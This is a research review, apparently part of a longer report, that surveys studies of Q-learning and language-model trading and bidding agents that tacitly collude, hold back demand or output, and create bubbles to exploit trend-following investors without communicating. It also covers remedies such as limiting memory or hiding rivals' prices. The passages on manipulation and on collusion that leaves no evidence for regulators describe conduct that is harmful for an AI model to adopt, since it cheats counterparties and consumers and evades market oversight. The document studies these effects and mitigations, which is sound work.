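Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, put learning algorithms in the place of Kyle's informed trader. In each round, two algorithms learn the value of a new asset and choose how much to trade. Noise traders add random orders. A further group of investors ignores news and buys ξ units less for every 1 that the price rises. The market maker wants to avoid both holding the asset and mispricing it, and sets

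p = [ξy + ξ²v̄ + θE(v|y)]/(ξ² + θ),

where v̄ is the average value, E(v|y) is the estimate of v from total orders, and θ is the weight on mispricing.

The formula covers both kinds of price. It gives Kyle's price when ξ is close to zero, and when ξ is large, each extra order raises the price by about 1/ξ. The experiments set θ at 0.1 and ξ at 500 or 5. Dou and colleagues describe the market maker as concentrating on finding the right price when ξ is 5, but the estimate of v still has a weight of only 0.4%. The results are therefore more informative about mechanical prices, like a coordinator's, than about prices set by inference.

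With a mechanical price, the two algorithms play the earlier quantity game, scaled by the size of the news. Each takes 1/3 when they compete. If they acted as one buyer, each would take 1/4, and its payoff would rise by 12.5%, from 1/9 to 1/8.

The algorithms used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method described earlier. Each one knew the current value and the previous round's value and price, and chose among 15 order sizes. After each round it updated its estimate Q for the order x it had made in situation s:

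new Q(s, x) = 0.99 × old Q(s, x) + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best Q in the next situation).

The algorithms chose at random at first, then gradually shifted to the orders with the highest estimates. Each experiment consisted of 1,000 separate runs. Each run continued until neither algorithm had changed its strategy for a million rounds, which took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds.

With ξ = 500 and little noise, the algorithms earned about 10% more than competing traders would, or roughly three quarters of the gain available to a cartel. Each made about 54 per round, almost all of it from the investors who ignore news. They did this without communicating, each maximising only its own profit.

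The algorithms held back because they had learned to punish each other. When Dou and colleagues added an unexpected order equal to 0.25% of an algorithm's usual trade, neither algorithm responded in the next round. When the extra order was 2.5% or more, both traded aggressively in the next round and, more weakly, in the one after. To test whether this response sustained the extra profit, Dou and colleagues removed the previous price from the algorithms' memory, and the extra profit disappeared.

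With 1,000 times as much noise, the algorithms still made about 54 each but no longer punished anything. Here the cause was a flaw in how they learned. If a large order coincides with noise orders in the same direction, the algorithm loses heavily, lowers its estimate of that order's value and rarely tries it again. If it gets lucky instead, it repeats the order until its estimate falls back to a realistic level. Large orders are more exposed to noise, so the algorithms gave up on too many of them. Colliard describes a similar failure in *AI trading algorithms can make markets less competitive*, where algorithms that set prices stop exploring too soon and settle on uncompetitive ones.

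Both kinds of restraint made prices less informative and markets less liquid, but the weight the algorithms gave to future profits affected them differently. With little noise, algorithms that gave future profits more weight held back more, but with a lot of noise the weight made hardly any difference.

### Planning against investors who chase trends

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), a follow-up by the same three economists, adds a planning module to the algorithms that anticipates how today's trades will affect later opportunities. The market includes positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs with limited means to correct mispricing.

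A simple example shows how speculators can profit from manipulating trend followers. Suppose a price starts at $100 and rises by $1 for every 100 units that the two groups hold in total. In the first round, the speculators buy 100 units at $101. The followers buy 80 units for each dollar of the latest rise, so in the second round they buy 80 units and the price rises to $101.80. In the third round, the followers buy 64 more units while the speculators sell all of theirs at $101.44, for a profit of $44. The followers then sell as the price falls back to $100.

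If the followers bought only 50 units per dollar, the speculators would have to sell at $100.75 and lose $25. In the simulations, too, the algorithms created bubbles when feedback trading was strong. They responded to real news by pushing the price beyond what the news justified, and then sold together.

Such a plan is hard for separate speculators to sustain because each has a reason to abandon it once the bubble is large, and because the others have little means of punishing whoever held back if a large bubble never forms. According to Dou, the algorithms overcame both problems with a compound version of the price-based punishments in the first study, again without communicating. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, reports that the simpler algorithms did not behave this way. That account shows the path of prices but does not quantify the profits.

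The basic idea is older than AI. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) credits De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann with showing that rational speculators may amplify feedback trading. It derives the same result for learning agents that trade with an automated market maker, a program that quotes prices by formula. The manipulation therefore needs only other participants who treat a rising price as a reason to buy, not a price-setter that can be fooled.

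A coordinator of computing resources could face a version of this manipulation if components stock up whenever the price rises. A component that could resell its allotment might buy extra units to start a rush, then sell them while others are buying. If components cannot resell, the manipulator would be left with units it did not need.

### From the simulation to a real market

The simulations leave out much of what might stop this behaviour in a real market. New traders can enter when profits are high, competitors may have different information, and regulators watch for manipulation.

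The first study partly addresses the point about competition. When Dou and colleagues raised the number of algorithms from two to nine, the algorithms' share of the possible cartel gain eventually fell and prices became more informative, as their theory predicted. But the possible gain grows with the number of traders. With a mechanical price, a cartel of nine would earn 2.8 times what nine competing traders earn, compared with 1.125 times for two. The number of algorithms was also fixed within each run, so high profits could not attract new traders.

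Evidence on entry is mixed. The Straits Times' *Wall Street's AI race is fuelling new fears of crowded trading* describes a model by Shuchen Meng and Xupeng Chen in which the extra profit from a trading signal halves in about a year and a half, compared with five to seven years when few investors used AI. That would leave less time to profit from private information. But Meng and Chen also found that investment portfolios have grown more alike as AI has spread. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that agents running the same model may share their errors. If so, entrants might copy the restraint instead of undercutting it.

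Goldstein argues that experiments on algorithms carry over to real markets better than experiments on people, because an algorithm has no awareness of being in a laboratory. That is a fair reply to the worry that subjects behave differently when watched, but it does not answer the objection about entry and surveillance, which is that the market itself is different. Goldstein expects people to keep trading alongside AI because they may have information that algorithms lack, and the team is studying how the two interact.

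Training time is another obstacle. At one round per second, day and night, 20 million rounds would take nearly eight months and 50 billion would take almost 1,600 years. Firms avoid the wait by training in simulated markets, as Dou and colleagues point out. But an algorithm that learned to cooperate with simulated rivals would then trade against real ones trained elsewhere, which might not respond to the same signals.

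*Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) notes that the market maker in this research follows a fixed rule and that real markets do not separate market makers from speculators so neatly. Dou and colleagues report that their results also hold when the market maker uses Q-learning, which answers only the first point. They call the study a proof of concept and want later work to use models fitted to market data.

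Surveillance may protect against collusion less than it appears to, because enforcement usually relies on evidence of communication or intent, and these algorithms leave no evidence of either. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* concludes that a regulator would need statistics that track how prices move over time.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement and the traders made no agreement. Dou and colleagues instead define collusion by its results. Under their definition, traders collude when they earn more than they would by competing and any of them could gain in the short term by deviating at the others' expense. They accept that behavior produced by the learning flaw would not count under a stricter definition that requires punishment.

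The distinction matters more for choosing a remedy than for measuring the harm. Removing the previous price from the algorithms' memory ended the restraint that depended on punishment, but Dou and colleagues warn that limiting memory or complexity could make the learning flaw worse. A coordinator would therefore need to know which problem it had before choosing a remedy.

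## How AI agents behave when their actions move a price

The Q-learning traders described earlier needed at least 20 million rounds to settle. Language models have already learned textbook economics, and two of them can work together to lower a shared price within five rounds.

An agent whose demand moves a price may ignore that effect, use it for its own benefit, or hold back jointly with other agents. *Institutional AI* (2026), an experiment in which language models run competing firms, separates the three corresponding benchmarks: price-taking, the Nash equilibrium and the outcome with the highest joint profit. Every participant in the Nash equilibrium anticipates its own effect on the price, so an agent that reaches it is not a price-taker, even though many studies call this outcome "competitive".

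### Agents that bid for a shared resource

Yao and colleagues ran Gemini Pro agents in two games where buyers' choices set the price. One used Kelly's rule, which divides a resource among buyers in proportion to their payments. The other was the quantity game from the discussion of Stackelberg models, with every number multiplied by 15. In that game, two agents value each unit at 15, and the price equals the total number of units they buy. The last row of the table assumes that the price also equals the marginal cost of supply.

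| | Price-taking | Nash equilibrium | Buyers' joint best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity for each agent | 7.5 | 5 | 3.75 |
| Price | 15 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Agents' combined payoff | 0 | 50 | 56.25 |
| Surplus, including the supplier's | 112.5 | 100 | 84.4 |

In the simplest prompt, Yao and colleagues gave each agent the payoff formula and asked it to maximise its payoff in the current round only. Repeated play led to the Nash equilibrium. The agents used their influence on the price, but they did not have to discover it, because the formula showed how an agent's own bid affected its share.

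A second prompt asked the agents to maximise their total payoff over a stated number of rounds. The agents then changed their choices slowly, and the outcome depended on their first moves. When the prompt left out the number of rounds, their behaviour became unstable and differed between models.

The third prompt included advice on how to cooperate: bid well below the Nash level as a signal, match low bids and punish high ones. It also included the reason, which is that if everyone cuts their bids by the same factor, the shares stay the same and the costs fall. In one run under Kelly's rule, each agent valued the whole resource at 2, and both began at the Nash bid of 0.5. They soon cut their bids to 0.1 and 0.2, and agent 1 chose to stay at 0.1 so that the other might match it. Over successive ten-round runs, the pair approached their joint best payoff.

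If both agents bid 0.1, each would earn 0.9 instead of 0.5. But either could earn 1.21 for one round by raising its bid to 0.35, so the arrangement lasts only if each expects the other to react. The prompt told them to react, so the experiment shows that the agents can carry out a plan to hold a price down. It is weaker evidence that they would think of such a plan themselves.

The agents also cooperated in the quantity game. Both started at 5. Agent 1 cut to 4 in the second round, the other followed, and both were at 3.75 by the fifth. Yao and colleagues then forced one agent to buy 5.625, its most profitable one-round deviation. The other responded with 5, slightly more than the 4.69 that would have been best for itself, and returned to 3.75 once the first had cut back. Cooperation broke down in the last two rounds. One agent raised its quantity to 4.5 in the next-to-last round, and an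 agent played its exact best reply in the last.

### What the bidders' gain leaves out

Yao and colleagues define social welfare as the sum of the agents' net payoffs, which leaves out the coordinator's receipts. By this measure, price-taking has the lowest welfare in the table and joint restraint has the highest. If the supplier's profit is also counted, the order reverses. Moving from the Nash equilibrium to joint restraint raises the buyers' payoff by 6.25 but lowers the total surplus by 15.6.

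Under Kelly's rule with fixed capacity, the two agents waste nothing by cutting their bids equally. Each still gets half the resource, and their gain comes entirely from paying the coordinator less. (The 3/4 bound on efficiency loss concerns total value before payments, so lower payments alone do not affect it.) However, the price then tracks the value of extra capacity much less closely. Another unit is worth 2 to these agents. The price would be 2 under price-taking, 1 at the Nash equilibrium and 0.2 if each agent bid 0.1. That last price is a tenth of what another unit is worth, even though the current division looks perfectly fair.

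This motive for holding back is weaker when agents bid with credits that have no outside use, as in Google's chip market, because if every team saves credits, the savings buy nothing extra later.

Groups of more than two agents cooperated when they could see one another's individual choices. When they saw only the total, they behaved erratically and did not approach the best joint outcome. The total was all they needed to calculate their payoffs, but it did not show who was cooperating. Seeing only the total is the condition closest to price-based coordination, because a shared price normally reveals only total demand. Cooperation also ended when the agents differed greatly in how much they valued the resource, and they switched abruptly to best replies.

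### Sellers that hold back against each other

In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026), each language model ran a firm that sold a commodity, choosing how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering its costs. Each model saw its own history, total production and the market price, and kept notes for later rounds. The researchers did not tell the models the rule that set the price. They prompted each model to maximize profit and encouraged it to explore many strategies.

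With two firms, each produces 150 units at the Nash equilibrium, and the price is 1. GPT-4 settled on that quantity in all three runs against each of two programs, one that always produced 150 and one that played its best reply to the previous round. A price-taking seller with GPT-4's unit cost of 0.5 would have kept expanding until the price fell to 0.5, so GPT-4 behaved as a price-anticipating seller would. GPT-4 tried other quantities before settling, but the answer was already in its prompt, which said that it had produced about 150 units at a price of 1 "last time".

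When two GPT-4 agents faced each other, they cut production, sometimes to half the Nash level. In nine runs of 300 rounds each, the average price over the last 50 rounds ranged from 110% to more than 180% of the Nash price, and prices sometimes passed 200%.

The market's price rule made it unusually profitable for firms to restrict output together. With two firms, the price is 300 divided by total production, so their combined revenue is 300 however little they produce. If both halve their output, the price doubles and each firm's profit rises from 60 to 97.5. Deeper joint cuts would raise profits further, so there is no monopoly price at which cutting output stops being worthwhile. The same agents might hold back less in a market where a higher price loses more sales.

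Deshpande and Jacobson argue that the restraint was deliberate because the agents kept choosing nearly the best level of investment while they underproduced, and because production would have returned to the Nash level in about three rounds if both had switched to best replies at any point. This evidence does not settle the matter, since the best investment was always the maximum allowed, which the prompt listed as the firm's previous choice. The three-round estimate also assumes that the firms know the price rule, whereas GPT-4 had to infer it from results that also depended on a changing opponent. A sudden increase in one firm's output would have been a better test, because it would have shown whether the other retaliated.

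In markets of five unequal firms, prices were 12% to 32% above the Nash level. The four largest firms produced less than their Nash quantities, while the smallest, with 5% of the market, produced more than its Nash quantity and earned more than twice its Nash profit. These agents saw only total production, so hiding individual choices does not always prevent restraint, although it did in Yao and colleagues' games.

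Deshpande and Jacobson also replaced some of the language models with programs that play best replies. Replacing the largest firm moved prices towards the Nash level, and replacing the two largest, which together had 60% of the market, brought prices almost all the way there. A coordinator could impose a similar rule on its largest components, but a firm that plays best replies still uses its own influence on the price, so the coordinator would need a different rule to get the price-taking outcome.

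### How the model, the prompt and the history change the result

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) compared models from four companies in the same market. Four sellers set prices for similar products over 200 rounds, without communicating. Lee prompted them to maximize long-run profit but did not tell them how demand worked. Lee ran each of 11 model combinations 20 times and measured how much of the gap between Nash profit and monopoly profit the sellers captured.

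Four Claude Haiku 4.5 sellers captured 79% of it, four Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite sellers 72%, and four DeepSeek sellers 24%. Four GPT-5 nano sellers captured none, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. An observer who looked only at profits could have mistaken their behavior for competition.

Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Only the market with one seller running each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Two GPT-5 nano sellers out of four were enough to keep any market from settling. Where the other models shared a market, Gemini opened with the highest price and earned the least of the three, because its rivals priced just below it. Similarly, in the two-component example, the component that cuts its demand gains less than half as much as the other component.

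Prompt wording affects some models more than others. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) tested proprietary and open-source models in a pricing game with two prompts, one of which stressed competition. On an index where 0 is the Nash level and 1 the monopoly level, the competitive prompt lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's median from 1.08 to 0.03 and GPT-5's from 0.54 to 0.36, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's stayed above 1. Each of these three models had only three to five runs per prompt, but a designer who tested the competitive prompt on Haiku alone would have drawn the wrong conclusion about Sonnet.

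An agent's written reasoning can also affect its prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes earlier work by Fish and colleagues, who inserted worries about price wars into the agents' reasoning. The agents then charged significantly more, which suggests that fear of retaliation helped keep prices up.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used the open model DeepSeek-R1 and varied the sellers' patience, information and number. They set patience by prompting agents to maximise profit over longer or shorter periods.

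| Sellers | Price above the Nash level |
|---|---|
| Two patient | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |
| Two patient, one a larger model than the other | 21% |

Two short-sighted sellers charged roughly the Nash price. A patient language model paired with a Q-learning program also failed to sustain high prices, apparently because the two could not interpret each other's moves.

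In this experiment, adding sellers helped only once there were more than three, but Lee's four Claude sellers still captured most of the monopoly gain. A designer therefore cannot rely on any fixed number of agents to keep a price competitive.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence on how the information agents receive affects their prices. Agents charged about the monopoly price when they had a full record of past rounds, including the rival's prices. Hiding the rival's price and replacing the full record with a summary each roughly halved the markup over the Nash price. An agent with both restrictions, which also assigned probabilities to a range of prices and revised them only every 50 rounds, kept 13% of the possible markup. Having agents give a set of probabilities instead of a single price, with no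 other change, had no such effect. Each result is an average of five runs.

The agents' notes suggest a reason. When agents saw full histories and their rival's prices, 96% to 99% of the notes discussed the rival. When they saw summaries and the rival's prices were hidden, 3% to 6% did, and the agents mostly looked for prices that had been profitable for them before.

This kind of restriction can fail when another agent keeps the price high. In a single run, Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that saw both prices with one that did not see its rival's. The second agent learned from its own sales that high prices were still profitable, raised its price after the first did, and took 71% of the profit in the last 100 rounds. Components that see only a shared price could learn that low demand benefits them if one large component keeps the price down for long enough.

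Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, tested a market with a price much like λ. Four generators bid to supply power, and the price at each point on the grid was the dual variable of the power balance there. The generators used reinforcement learning, not language models, and saw only their own results and the public prices. In some cases they still learned to keep profits high in ways consistent with tacit collusion, while in others profits were high without clear signs of coordination.

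### Restraint without a plan

An agent can also hold back by mistake. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated a classic experiment by the economist Vernon Smith, with 11 buyers and 11 sellers. Each trader knew only its own limit price. Traders posted offers one at a time, and a trade occurred when a bid met an ask. In equilibrium, six units trade at $2.00.

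Smith's human traders came close to this within five rounds. GPT-5.4 agents averaged only 2.2 to 3.8 trades per round and achieved 36% to 67% of the possible gains. They often improved their offers one cent at a time and ran out of turns before reaching a deal. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini did better, rising from 79% of the possible gains in the first round to 91% in the fifth. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranged from 58% to 83%.

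The GPT-5.4 buyers and sellers all held out for better terms, but the average price stayed between $1.82 and $2.13 and moved in no consistent direction. The main result was lost trade. Struski and colleagues therefore warn against treating prices away from equilibrium as proof of collusion, since agents may fail to reach equilibrium without colluding.

AI agents can also bid low out of habit. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested GPT-4o in auctions where the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid. GPT-4o bid 82% to 88% of what the item was worth to it in all three, although bidding below value makes sense only when the winner pays its own bid. It was evidently applying one rule of thumb without working out how its bid would affect the price. Newer models in the study more often worked out the right bid or stated that they should bid their true value.

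A coordinator receives less demand whether an agent understates it for gain or out of habit, but the remedy differs. A payment rule that removes the gain from understating demand will not change a habit, though changing the prompt or the model might. Such a habit does not always harm the people the agents buy for. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which AI buyers' mistakes lower market prices so much that consumers gain overall.

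### Energy and computing

In *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026), ten GPT-5-mini buyers and ten GPT-5-mini sellers traded household electricity for 100 rounds. Buyers could always buy from the grid at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, and sellers could always sell to it at 10 cents. The market price was halfway between the lowest accepted bid and the highest accepted ask. Each agent received its role, the two grid prices, the type of auction and its own last ten bids and rewards, along with an instruction to maximise its surplus over future rounds.

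The price rose from about 14 cents to 18 and was still rising at the end. Sellers kept asking for slightly more, and buyers kept accepting because 18 cents was still cheaper than the grid. The amount traded stayed high, so the higher price mainly moved money from buyers to sellers.

Lotfi and colleagues describe this as a rise above the Nash equilibrium price of 15 cents, but any common price between 10 and 20 cents is also an equilibrium of a single round. If everyone bids and asks 18, for example, a buyer that lowers its bid alone loses its trade, and so does a seller that raises its ask. The experiment therefore shows that the buyers conceded to the sellers in a market with many equilibria, although they could have held the price down by acting together.

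Buyers did better in the market studied in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026), where four GPT-5.1 sellers offered expert services to four GPT-5.1 buyers who could not judge which service they needed. Prices ended up lower than in similar experiments with people. The buyers looked for low prices and ignored the markups that would have shown them when a seller had a reason to cheat. They could choose among sellers or stay out of the market, and competition for their business brought prices down. A component that buys from a single coordinator cannot switch sellers, so it can lower the price only by demanding less.

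Tests with computing resources are scarcer. *Learning to Strategically Acquire Resources in Competition* (2026) mentions companies that need cloud computing to train a model by a deadline while their combined demand moves the price, but its buyers are purpose-built learning algorithms. *Market-Bench* (2026) uses language models, which play retailers with limited funds and submit sealed bids for scarce stock. The highest bids win. This is close to a budgeted market for chips, except that a retailer can resell what it buys, so money it saves still has value.

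Agents can also shift demand together in response to shared signals other than prices. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), a broadcast warning made agents built on one model crowd onto one road, although individual agents would have gained by switching. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) found a similar problem in job scheduling, where nine agents chose between two places to run their remaining jobs. After the agents saw a record of a success at the first place, more jobs finished, but the agents crowded there and left capacity idle at the second. Sending seven to the first and two to the second would have been feasible.

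The agents in these two experiments can move a price without trying to. If many copies respond to a price in the same way, total demand jumps when the price changes, and the coordinator needs a smaller step size to keep its updates from overshooting.

### From sellers' prices to a component's demand

Most of the evidence comes from sellers that set their own prices. They can see a rival's price and match it, which gives them an easy way to signal and punish. A component that responds to λ chooses a quantity instead, and it usually sees only the combined effect of everyone else's choices. Games in which agents choose quantities are therefore a better guide, but their results conflict. Yao and colleagues' agents failed to cooperate when they saw only totals, while Deshpande and Jacobson's five sellers still held back output.

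The prompts differ just as much. Yao and colleagues gave agents the payoff formula and, in one version, the strategy. In the studies by Lee, by Deshpande and Jacobson, and by Keppo and colleagues, agents had to learn from results. A real component's prompt would probably fall between these, because its owner might describe the market's rules but would rarely know the other components' costs.

The models are another limitation. Deshpande and Jacobson ran GPT-4 between August 2024 and March 2025, and Lee used each company's cheapest model with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. More capable agents might find their best individual demand more reliably, but we can't tell from that whether they would cooperate. The short length of the experiments is less of a problem, because 300 rounds take five hours in a market that clears once a minute.

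The two-component example suggests a way to tell the explanations apart. An experimenter could place one language model among programs that take the price as given, and change only the number of programs. A price-taking agent would ask for half a unit every time. An agent that works out its influence on the price would ask for 1/3 with one program, 0.455 with nine and 0.495 with 99. An agent that bids low out of habit would ask for about the same reduced amount in all three markets. The experimenter could then replace the programs with copies of the agent and see whether demand falls further.
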